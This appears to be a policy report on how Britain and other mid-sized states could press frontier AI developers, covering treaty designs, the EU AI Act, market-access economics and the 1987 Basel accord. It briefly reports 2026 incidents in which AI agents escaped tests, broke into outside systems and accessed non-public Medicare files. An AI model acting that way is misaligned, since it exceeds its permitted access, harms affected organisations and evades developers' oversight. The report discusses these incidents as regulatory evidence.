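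> If an independent evaluator finds that a model exceeds a danger threshold in Annex B, the developer shall suspend its release and use until the evaluator confirms that the risk has fallen below the threshold. Participating states shall keep any model released or used in breach of this rule off their markets.

At this level, the developer may lose months of revenue, its home government gives up some control over a strategic industry, and customers in the participating states lose a product. According to Hindustan Times, the September call by 22 leaders favoured independent evaluations but did not specify the thresholds that would trigger action. Amodei has moved closer to this level. In a November essay, he proposed testing, auditing and independent evaluators as principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

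To check compliance, evaluators need access to the company's premises and records. MIRI borrows the short-notice inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention and would give a state five days to answer an inquiry. The minimum text should fix the thresholds in advance, protect the evaluator from dismissal by the company, and make the consequence of a failed test take effect without a further vote. If governments have to agree on a penalty after each failed test, the developer's home government will have a chance to block it each time.

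The highest level is limits on development.

> No party shall carry out, or allow on its territory, a training run of more than 10^24 operations.

In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. The promise was voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves with input from governments. A binding limit would burden American and Chinese developers the most, and everyone would give up some benefits of better AI. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count and watch. Research is harder to monitor because it can happen on a whiteboard, so inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

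A limit at this level requires at least that both the United States and China accept it and let inspectors in. A limit that binds only countries without frontier developers would require almost no sacrifice and have almost no effect. The text also needs terms for lifting the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found that none of the comparable treaties it examined specified when its purpose would be complete. It recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions for allowing more development.

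Finke suggests that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members could leave in time if an outsider started to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the other members can ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A short notice period makes it easier for nervous governments to sign, but also for one of them to leave and race.

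People who disagree about the objective can still support the same demand at the lower levels. Incident reports would help Leicht's defenders, AISI's testers and anyone who hopes that evidence of danger will eventually lead to a treaty. But ControlAI and MIRI have reason to worry about an agreement that stops there, since governments may treat the subject as settled for several years. Britain could reduce that risk by writing the next step into the first agreement, such as a date by which governments will use incident reports and test results to decide on independent verification. If Washington refuses even a date, Britain would have to decide whether an agreement on reports alone is worth signing.

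## Using domestic rules and technical standards

The UK Parliament can pass a law without US approval, so legislation is an obvious source of leverage for a mid-sized state, but most of the conduct it wants to change happens abroad. A national rule can still influence that conduct if companies find it easier to follow the rule everywhere than to run two versions of a product. Other governments may also copy the rule, or engineers may write its content into a technical standard that companies in many countries use. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's success at exporting its rules the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article, and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same name.

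Apple's responses to two EU laws show that whether a company applies a rule outside the EU can depend on the type of rule. When the EU required phones to have a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide rather than make two kinds of phone. But Apple at first allowed rival app stores on iPhones only in the EU, where the law required it to. Software can check where a customer is, so a separate version for the EU cost Apple little.

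### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

Bradford argues that companies follow one jurisdiction's rules worldwide only when five conditions all hold: the jurisdiction has a large market, it can enforce its rules, it prefers strict ones, the targets of its regulation cannot move elsewhere, and companies cannot sensibly vary the regulated conduct between markets. The EU often meets all five, but Britain meets few of them for frontier AI.

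Market size matters because a company can leave a market if complying with the rules costs more than the customers are worth. The EU has about 450 million people and the UK about 69 million, so much lower compliance costs would make the UK not worth serving.

Enforcement takes both expertise and penalties. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Developers share their models voluntarily, however, so Britain has the expertise but not the penalties.

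A rule also has to be stricter than the ones a company already follows. California and the EU both have binding duties for frontier developers, so a British law that repeated theirs would give British officials their own information but change little about how developers build models. It might still be a nuisance for developers, who would have to fill in a third set of forms if Britain defined reportable harms in its own way. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found the Californian and European definitions already differ.

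Consumers rarely move abroad because of a product rule, which helps to explain why rules on chemicals and food spread easily to other countries. A British rule on selling AI models to British customers would have the same advantage, but a rule on training models would not, because nearly all frontier training happens outside the UK and Google could move the training it does in London.

### Which duties a developer can confine to one country

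The most disputed condition for AI is whether a company can behave differently in different markets. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views. Christoph argues that companies can do this more easily with AI than they could with data protection. Companies that rebuilt their databases for the EU's privacy law had no reason to maintain a weaker system for everyone else, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the full risk assessment only for European customers. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs so much that signatories will follow the code everywhere.

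Both can be right, because they have different duties in mind.

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to one country? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and user documents | Yes, cheaply | None |
| Blocking a feature | Yes, if it can tell where users are | None |
| Testing before release | The delay, but not the findings | Users everywhere benefit from any repair |
| Changing how it trains the model | Only by training a second model | The change applies everywhere |
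| Protecting the model from theft | No | Everyone is safer |

If AISI finds a weakness before release and the developer repairs the model, users in other countries benefit too. But if British law required 30 days of testing before a British release, the developer could release the model in America immediately and in Britain a month later. British firms would be a month behind their competitors, while criminals abroad could already use the model against British targets. A testing duty works properly only if the developer delays release everywhere, and Britain could require this by law but would struggle to enforce it.

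Some rules affect more people than intended. The American order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Location is easier to check than nationality, however, and developers now have a strong reason to get better at checking both.

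### The EU AI Act since August 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

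The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it asked how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

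ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports why the European Commission had to question the two companies again about AI incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a useful law would also have to require monitoring.

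Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official answered that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A court may reject that reading. The gap also matters outside the EU, because a state without frontier developers finds it easiest to regulate what companies sell, and some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened before the models reached the market.

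It is also unclear how much outside scrutiny the Act requires. Virkkunen described testing by external experts as an obligation for very capable models, but Schwab and colleagues think the rules do not require a third party. They also note that the code of practice, which has the most detailed safety provisions, binds only its signatories, and that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

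The Commission has not announced a breach or a fine. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources said the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. In four months of enforcement, the EU has obtained answers from American companies, which Britain has no power to compel, but it has not yet shown that it can make a developer change a model.

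### What mid-sized jurisdictions have enacted

Other countries could extend the Act's reach by copying it. The best available evidence on whether they have is the study by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and the EU. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

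One paper covering twenty jurisdictions found 101 relevant documents, 42 of which define general-purpose AI or something close to it. The documents contain 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six are in binding law, and 90 involve companies or agencies assessing themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. Very few of the twenty legally require developers to evaluate their models. The paper's abstract names only the EU, while its detailed findings add South Korea, under its 2025 Framework Act.

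Several governments have copied the AI Act's category of high-risk uses, which might cover an AI system that screens job applicants. None has adopted by name its category for general-purpose models, which is more relevant to influencing frontier developers. Chile came close with a bill that would bind developers. One Chilean expert described the government's text as closely modelled on the AI Act, and two expected it to go no further in its present form. The drafts in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have not become law either.

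These counts cover what the documents require, and practice can differ. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a non-binding document may carry more weight in Japan than in the UK. Schwab and colleagues also built their categories partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's lead look larger. They chose the sample to cover a range of countries, so it does not represent all mid-sized states. Even with these limits, the evidence does not suggest that copied laws already impose similar duties on frontier developers across countries.

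### Britain's unused threat

From 2021 British ministers pursued what they called a "pro-innovation" approach, which left existing regulators to deal with AI where people used it, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Labour promised in 2024 to go further, but its bill has still not appeared. The government's tone changed in September, when officials told developers that they expected full visibility of new models and threatened to legislate for transparency, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 12 October Narayan told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

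The most concrete proposal is mandatory incident reporting. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the government is considering how to require it by law. Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the duty might apply only to "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. A hospital can report a break-in to its network but may never learn whose AI agent did it, because only a reporting duty on the developer would reveal that.

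A government can benefit from threatening a law even if it never passes it, because companies may cooperate to avoid it. Suppose, using invented figures, that cooperating with AISI costs a developer £4 million a year and a statute would cost it £20 million a year. If cooperation would certainly prevent the statute, the developer should cooperate if it thinks the chance of legislation would otherwise be above 20 per cent. If cooperation only halves that chance, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If Parliament will legislate anyway, the developer gains nothing by cooperating. Ministers therefore have to convince companies that they will legislate if companies refuse to cooperate and will hold back if companies agree.

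AISI regained early access to American models in October, within weeks of the September warning. The threat may have made the companies more helpful, but it was the White House that had been blocking access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan himself credited conversations with the US government. A British statute in force during the block would have left the developers with contradictory instructions from two governments, and they would have been unlikely to obey the smaller one.

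A threat of this kind loses credibility each time the government could act and doesn't. A developer that saw the 2024 promise go unfulfilled will take the next one less seriously, especially now that Burnham wants international principles first. Disagreement inside government also weakens the threat, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Success can weaken it too, because a government with good voluntary access has less reason to spend parliamentary time on a law.

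Two parliamentary committees have proposed measures that could make ministers more credible. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to obtain models or stop their release. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI that could pause dangerous training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

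The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be a quicker route. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, although the government is resisting a separate proposal for a single cyber regulator. Ministers could accept a power to require incident reports and test access that would take effect soon after the Manchester summit unless an international agreement provided the same things. Developers would then have a reason to lobby in Washington for such an agreement, because it would spare them a separate British regime.

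### What would give AISI's standards force

Britain can write technical standards without passing a law. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that several existing safety practices have fallen behind. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and is "not seeking to mandate requirements". 10 Downing Street has promised details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami later in December.

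AISI can build on the work of the international network of testing institutes, which completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. American officials are more likely to accept a method that their own testers helped to develop than one that the UK demands they use.

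A standard only describes how to do something. Companies follow it when they would otherwise lose a sale, a contract or a court case. Governments can refer to a standard in law or require it of their suppliers, as Japan does with its check sheets for buying generative AI. Insurers can ask whether companies follow it, and judges can treat it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The principles that King Charles launched on 4 December have no such support, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they were not designed to shape regulation.

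AISI's best opportunity may be to influence European technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. Schwab and colleagues found that no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models. If European standards bodies adopted methods that AISI had developed, those methods would carry legal weight across the EU market without a British statute. British experts can contribute through the British Standards Institution, which belongs to the European bodies. But EU rules reserve the deciding votes on these standards for bodies from the EU and its closest partners, so Britain would depend on others to adopt its methods.

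AISI also depends on developers to grant it access voluntarily, so it is badly placed to propose a test that their next model would fail. Ministers could reduce this conflict of interest by having AISI write the test methods and letting another body, such as the regulator the committee wants, decide what counts as a pass.

### What a state can extract after harm on its territory

Governments are in a stronger position to demand answers from AI companies after an incident at home. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update. Australia could ask about a specific intrusion into a government system, which is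 much harder for a company to dismiss than a general concern about AI.

Australia's parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI shows the attraction and the weakness of this approach. An Australian committee can summon witnesses and documents within the country, but it can't enforce a summons in California. A company with Australian customers still has good reason to appear, and its answers go on the public record. The committee will find it harder to get a lasting change in how the company tests agents, because it can recommend a law but can't pass one.

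Australia also had little law it could use. Schwab and colleagues found that Australia's one binding rule on assessing systemic risk covers suppliers of internet services but not model developers, and that its AI safety institute has no enforcement powers. Computer-crime law probably helps less than one might expect, since it usually requires that a person intended to break in.

British MPs had a similar experience, although they had no intrusion of their own to investigate. They invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The finding was valuable evidence for a bill, but it did not oblige the companies to do anything.

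An incident helps most when a government has already drafted the legal duty it wants to impose, because public anger fades within months and legislation started from scratch takes longer than that. Britain could have a reporting clause ready for the next breach, or preferably in force before it.

### Do rules travel only while nobody is paying attention?

History gives some support to Leicht's claim that foreign rules shaped American technology only while few politicians were paying attention, but the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, is an exception. The US government lobbied against REACH for years before the EU adopted it in 2006, yet American manufacturers still complied and other countries borrowed from it. Manufacturers complied despite the political attention because each wanted European customers and had no practical way to refuse.

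In 2012 the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for the carbon emissions of their flights to and from Europe. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from taking part, and the EU suspended the charge for long-distance flights. Whether companies can resist such rules seems to depend on whether their home government gives them a way to refuse together. Attention makes that more likely, and this is the strongest part of Leicht's argument.

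The claim has been only partly tested on frontier AI. Trump told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still answered the Commission's questions. Press coverage even helped the Commission by revealing incidents that officials had not known about. A duty to provide information can evidently survive considerable political attention. If the Commission opens formal investigations this winter, Washington's response will better show whether a fine or an order to change a model can survive it too. A British rule would have less protection, because developers could do without the British market more easily than the EU's.

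### How far British law could reach

British law meets some of the four tests of leverage better than others. Providing incident reports and test access would be a small burden for a large developer, so it would probably comply rather than fight, but for the same reason, threatening to require them would put little pressure on it. Requiring them would also do Britain little harm, at least until a developer delayed a British release or Washington objected. The biggest weakness is doubt about whether Britain would really use the law, which ministers could fix fairly quickly by accepting a clause with a start date. A statute can last for decades, but one that applies only when a company releases a model will lose value as more of the danger arises inside the company before then.

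The strongest demand Britain could back with its own law is probably testing before release. This would work only for models that a developer wants to sell in Britain and that the US government allows it to share. Common technical standards are possible if a larger regulator adopts AISI's methods, which Britain can encourage but not compel. For independent verification to have consequences, the government would have to ban failing models from the British market, and a developer would take that threat seriously only if it had enough to lose there.

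## Using access to the home market

A developer that defies the British government could lose the profit it makes from British customers. The government can fine the developer, exclude its models from the market or refuse to buy them for the public sector.

Fines work best on companies that want to stay in the country's market. The Online Safety Act, a 2023 law on illegal and harmful content, lets the communications regulator Ofcom fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 for lacking age checks and ignoring a request for information, and the site now checks ages. But a company can avoid future fines by leaving, and a regulator can collect past ones only if it has a way to reach the company's money. The American message board 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court in 2025 and refused to pay its fine. A very high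 maximum fine therefore adds little to the pressure that comes from wanting to keep access to the market.

To exclude a developer, the government would have to order app stores and cloud companies to stop supplying its models. Anthropic made 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google have large British businesses to protect, so they would probably obey. An open-weight model is much harder to exclude because users already have copies.

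Refusing to buy is simpler, since a government can change supplier without a new law. The UK government's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI is voluntary and leaves future purchasing decisions open. But the sums are small relative to a developer's revenue. Anthropic has about 250 customers that each bring in at least $10 million a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. At the company's rate of sales in the first half of 2026, a ministry that spent $10 million would provide about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their public purchasing for hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. Pooling would probably do more to create rivals to the American developers than to change how those developers behave.

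### When a developer would stay

A developer should comply with a rule when leaving the market would cost it more than complying, counting the effects of each choice on its business elsewhere.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year at a 50 per cent profit margin and makes 4 per cent of its sales in the UK. Leaving the UK would cost it $1 billion a year in profit. If Britain admits a new model only on condition that the developer delays its worldwide release by two weeks for testing, the developer would comply, because two weeks of worldwide profit is $0.96 billion. A three-week delay would cost up to $1.44 billion, so the developer would leave instead. A coalition that accounted for 30 per cent of sales could obtain a three-month delay costing up to $6.25 billion, because leaving those markets would cost the developer $7.5 billion a year.

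The longest delay the developer will accept, in days, is 365 times the market's share of its profit, divided by the fraction of profit from the delayed weeks that it loses for good. The developer's size and margin don't affect the decision, because they change both sides of the comparison by the same proportion.

Britain has to make the worldwide delay a condition of entry to its market, because delaying the British release alone would cost the developer only about $38 million.

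### Britain's share of the market

The published figures for Britain mostly measure use, which is a poor guide to revenue. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports 2025 data in which the UK accounted for 3.2 per cent of the activity on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The United States accounted for 21.6 per cent. According to Anthropic, India ranked second in November 2025 with 5.8 per cent, so Britain's share can't have been higher than that.

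However, Reuters reported that nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales were in the United States, so an average American user brings in far more money than an average user elsewhere. If spending outside the United States were proportional to use, Britain would account for only about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's sales. The true figure is probably higher, since British companies can afford to spend more than those in many other countries. OpenAI has described the UK as one of its top three markets for paid subscribers and for developers who build on its models, although it has elsewhere said top five. The example's 4 per cent is therefore possible but may be too high.

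Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, an average of about 5 per cent each. One of them alone may matter more to Anthropic than the whole British market.

The 30 per cent coalition would have to be very broad. Fortune (2025) reported that the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Spain together had 15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, though their share of revenue could be higher or lower.

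The 50 per cent figure is Anthropic's approximate gross margin. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but leaving Britain would not save it the cost of training its models, so the relevant profit is what British customers pay minus the cost of running the models for them. Gross margin is close to this measure, and *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts it at roughly 50 per cent, using unaudited internal projections.

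### What a delay really costs

The $0.96 billion for a two-week delay is an upper limit. Customers keep paying for the previous model while they wait, and many will use the new one just as much when it arrives. The developer permanently loses the extra use that the new model would have attracted during those weeks and any customers who move to a rival. It loses less if its rivals have to wait too, so a rule that covers every developer costs each of them less than a demand aimed at it alone.

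The table applies the rule to the same $50 billion developer.

| Share of sales | Where the share comes from | Yearly profit lost by leaving | Longest delay if all delayed profit is lost | Longest delay if half is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | UK, estimated from Anthropic's sales | $0.35bn | 5 days | 10 days |
| 3.2% | UK, share of Claude.ai use | $0.8bn | 12 days | 23 days |
| 4% | UK, assumed | $1bn | 15 days | 29 days |
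| 15% | Five European countries, share of ChatGPT users | $3.75bn | 55 days | 110 days |
| 30% | Coalition, assumed | $7.5bn | 110 days | 219 days |

With a 3.2 per cent share, Britain could obtain 30 days of testing before a worldwide release only if the delay permanently cost the developer less than 39 per cent of those days' profit. With a 1.4 per cent share, the limit would be 17 per cent. The table is also based on one major release a year. A developer with four would face the delay four times, while leaving Britain would still cost it one year of British profit.

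The developer also has to consider its business in other countries. If leaving Britain alarmed foreign customers and cost it 1 per cent of its sales elsewhere, it would lose another $0.24 billion. Complying could be expensive too, if other governments then demanded their own tests. But if they accepted AISI's results, a single delay for testing would cover several countries, and the developer would have much more reason to agree.

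One year is also too short a period to show what British customers are worth to a company that expects to grow. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so those customers may be worth far more in future. A shortage of compute makes them worth less. Leicht points out that computing power can easily move from one use to another, and that exporters may prefer to use a limited supply for training or for customers at home. A developer with more demand than it can serve could leave Britain and lose almost nothing, because it could sell the same capacity elsewhere.

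### What happened when governments tested access

Italy came closest to excluding a major developer. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then listed its conditions, and on 28 April the service returned with a clearer privacy notice, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and an age question at sign-up. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company challenged in court.

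OpenAI gave way quickly because the changes were cheap and didn't require it to retrain the model. It also had to consider other EU countries, because data protection authorities across the EU had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT during the block. The Italian authority had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which told it in January 2025 that European law did not apply to the company. The authority ordered a block, but DeepSeek had little Italian revenue to protect because its app was free, and Italians could still download its open-weight models.

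Apple responded to a British order by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from British users in February 2025, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. This optional setting encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. The government dropped its first demand after talks with Washington and then issued another that covered only users in Britain, according to Reuters reporting in Newsbomb's *Apple*.

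The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment of 19 November in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) ended official secrecy about whether the notice existed, but did not settle whether it is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027, and that users outside Britain could still turn on the setting as of 21 November. In *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*, TechRadar expects the setting to remain unavailable in Britain for now.

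The British government arguably got part of what it wanted at home, because Apple can read backups that lack the extra encryption and give them to investigators. The government failed to change the product in other countries. British users lost a security feature, and Apple kept selling them phones.

The EU is a much larger market, but companies have withheld AI features there too. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after releasing it in Britain and the United States. In June 2024 Apple, citing European competition rules, announced that it would withhold its new AI features from the EU that year. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta's 2024 licence for models that handle both images and text excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. These companies may have been lobbying as well as avoiding legal risk, since a missing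 feature can turn customers against the regulator. They also lost little by waiting, because people who bought a phone did not pay separately for its AI.

Ofcom's action over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, shows how slowly a formal process can move. The regulator opened its investigation in January 2026 after reports that Grok was creating sexualised images of real people. In an update on 13 October, Ofcom (2026) said it had collected its evidence but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster, blocking Grok in January and restoring access within weeks, after X offered more safeguards.

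The British investigation led to changes before any ruling. Ofcom says X now consistently restricts pornography for accounts that have not passed an age check. The company behind Grok has also stopped UK-based users of its separate app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. These changes help British users, but a developer can replace its leading model more than once in nine months, so an investigation of this length would come too late to stop a dangerous release.

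Companies mostly changed their products in only one country or region, which was cheaper than leaving that market or changing the product everywhere. This can be enough for privacy or pornography, where the aim is to protect people in that country. It does much less for the risks of frontier AI, since hackers abroad can still use the unchanged version to attack British targets. Britain would therefore have to make access to its market depend on what a developer does worldwide, and in the Apple case it gave up the part of its demand that applied abroad.

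### London's market and the 1987 accord on bank capital

Access to the British market once helped produce a worldwide rule. Banks hold capital, mainly their shareholders' money, to absorb losses. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks complained that foreign competitors with less capital, especially Japanese ones, could lend more cheaply. Talks among a dozen countries in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision were moving slowly.

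In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England published their own common standard for bank capital. Other governments had to consider that their banks might need to meet it to expand in New York or London, the two most important centres of international banking. Japan joined the negotiations within months. The Basel Committee published a proposal in December 1987 and in July 1988 agreed on the final version, which required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

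The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gave the Anglo-American agreement much of the credit for breaking the deadlock. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in a 1998 article, also emphasised market power, but argued that American politicians mainly wanted to shift the cost of regulation onto Japanese banks. Neither account shows what Britain could have achieved without the United States.

The method is the part of this history that carries over. Two governments applied a rule to their own companies, made it relevant to everyone who wanted to do business in their markets, and gave other countries a reason to negotiate a shared version. A few governments with large markets could do the same with a test for frontier models. American developers might support the test if they already had to meet a similar standard at home and wanted their Chinese competitors to meet it too.

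But Britain's position is much weaker now. In 1987 the United States was its partner, while today Britain would be putting pressure on American companies. A large international bank could hardly avoid London, where the Bank of England could supervise its branch, but an AI developer can serve the rest of the world without Britain. Supervisors could also check a bank's capital ratio from its accounts, and there is no equally simple measure of how dangerous a model is. The nearest equivalent today would be a joint rule with the EU, which would add a larger market, as the United States did in 1987.

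### What exclusion would cost Britain

How much Britain loses depends mainly on how many developers refuse to comply. If only one refuses, it loses all its British business to its rivals, while Britain loses only the difference in quality between two good models. If every American developer refuses, or the White House forbids them to comply, Britain loses access to all American frontier models.

The developer in the example would lose $1 billion, or about £0.75 billion, which is 0.025 per cent of the UK's annual output of roughly £3 trillion. If excluding the developer reduced British output by more than that, Britain would lose more than the developer. Britain's loss could well be smaller than the developer's while good American alternatives remain. If none remained, Britain's loss would almost certainly exceed even the combined losses of several developers.

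Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 provides some evidence of the short-term harm from losing access. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe during the block. In their first paper, the Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. In a later version with a larger sample, experienced programmers did worse at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly did better. Companies relied on AI much less in 2023, so losing access now would probably hurt more.

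Open-weight models are the obvious replacement. Leicht thinks they are usually a generation behind the frontier, while Brookings describes the best Chinese ones as near the frontier and very cheap. Both can be true, and which matters more depends on the task. An older model may be adequate for summarising documents but not for defending a network. Leicht expects more industries to resemble high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to be microseconds faster than their rivals. In those industries, even a small gap in model quality would matter.

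Chinese developers could also stop publishing their best models once other countries depend on them, and the copies British users already had would gradually become outdated. Brookings adds that regulators and insurers may reject Chinese systems for power grids and hospitals, however cheap they are. Britain would need enough chips to run the models itself, and even Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia.

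Other countries offer fewer replacements. According to a count cited by Brookings, the United States released 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Brookings considers the Korean models weaker than the best American and Chinese ones. Leicht suggests that European allies could keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback in case they lose access to American models, but he opposes forcing people to use a weaker product to support a national company.

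Anirudh Suri, an investor who writes on technology and geopolitics, is more hopeful about switching. In *Digital swing states*, published in the Hindustan Times, he argues that mid-sized states could together make a credible threat to switch to open-weight models. They could require developers to build data centres locally and share their models' weights in exchange for market access. Better substitutes would make a threat of exclusion more credible. But developers would probably refuse to share their weights unless the market was enormous, because they would give up control of their most valuable product. Sharing weights would also make the models harder to control.

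### What the British market can obtain

Exclusion from the British market would cost a large developer at most a few per cent of its profit, and less if it could sell the capacity this freed elsewhere. Britain's own losses would be modest as long as rival developers complied, but very high if they all left.

Ministers probably would not shut a developer out of the UK market, because British companies would object as soon as their competitors abroad had a better model. The government would be more credible if it first refused to buy from a developer that withheld access for testing, and then excluded a single model that had failed a published test. Neither step would cut customers off from the developer's other products.

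British customers will probably remain valuable to AI developers for years, but repeated threats to restrict access to them will weaken the UK's leverage. Each dispute gives developers a reason to build systems that can disable a feature in one country, and those systems make the next partial withdrawal easier.

By setting conditions on access to its market, Britain alone could get developers to report incidents and to test models before release, provided that testing delays the worldwide release by no more than a few weeks. It could also require independent verification and impose consequences on a developer that failed a test its rivals had passed, although the developer could respond by withdrawing the failed model only from Britain. To keep such a model off the market elsewhere, Britain would need partners with a much larger share of sales. Britain could not use market access to secure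 limits on development, because a limit that halved a developer's profit would be worth accepting only if the countries imposing it had provided at least half of the developer's profit before the limit.

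## Using security cooperation and model testing

British testers and security agencies do work that both AI developers and the US government find useful. AISI finds weaknesses in models before criminals can exploit them. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, knows how attackers break into networks. Britain also shares intelligence with the United States and lets American forces use bases on its territory. Ministers could offer more of this help, or threaten to provide less, to gain a say over frontier AI.

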